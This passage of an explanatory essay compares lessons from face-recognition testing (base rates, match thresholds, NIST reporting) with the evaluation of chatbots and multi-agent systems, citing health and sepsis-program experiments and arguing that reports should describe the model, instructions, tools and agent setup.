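Of the lessons from face recognition, the one about base rates applies best to other AI systems. Suppose a chatbot sends 95% of people with an emergency and 5% of everyone else to hospital, and 1 in 1,000 users has an emergency (all invented figures). Fewer than 2% of the people it sends to hospital would have an emergency. If the same chatbot were tested on cases of which half were emergencies, that share would be 95%.

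The idea of a match threshold applies less well to other AI systems. A police force can change its threshold by typing in a number and can predict the direction of the effect. A chatbot has no such number to control when it advises calling an ambulance. Its advice depends on the model's training, its instructions and the user's wording, as the two people with similar headaches found. The sepsis program does make a yes-or-no decision, but the agents chose the cutoff, and that choice changed when they worked in a team.

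It is also harder to agree on what counts as an error. In the health experiment, three doctors had to agree on the right action for each scenario, and other doctors might have chosen differently in borderline cases. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Another language model graded the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7. The criteria were based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and someone with different principles could give different grades.

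The most important difference between face recognition and language models is that, for most face recognition algorithms, a formula connects verification and search. A language model's output depends on the user, the instructions and the other agents. No known formula predicts its results with patients from an exam score, and Bean and colleagues found that even tests with simulated patients predicted those results poorly. Testing in the setting of use is therefore more important for language models than for face recognition, where a buyer can calculate part of the answer.

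NIST's reporting list still works for chatbots and agents if evaluators replace the threshold with a description of the setup: the model's version, its instructions, its tools, and which people or other agents take part. For example, a report on Mythos Preview's sepsis program would need to include whether one agent or nine wrote it, because the two setups differed by 59 percentage points.
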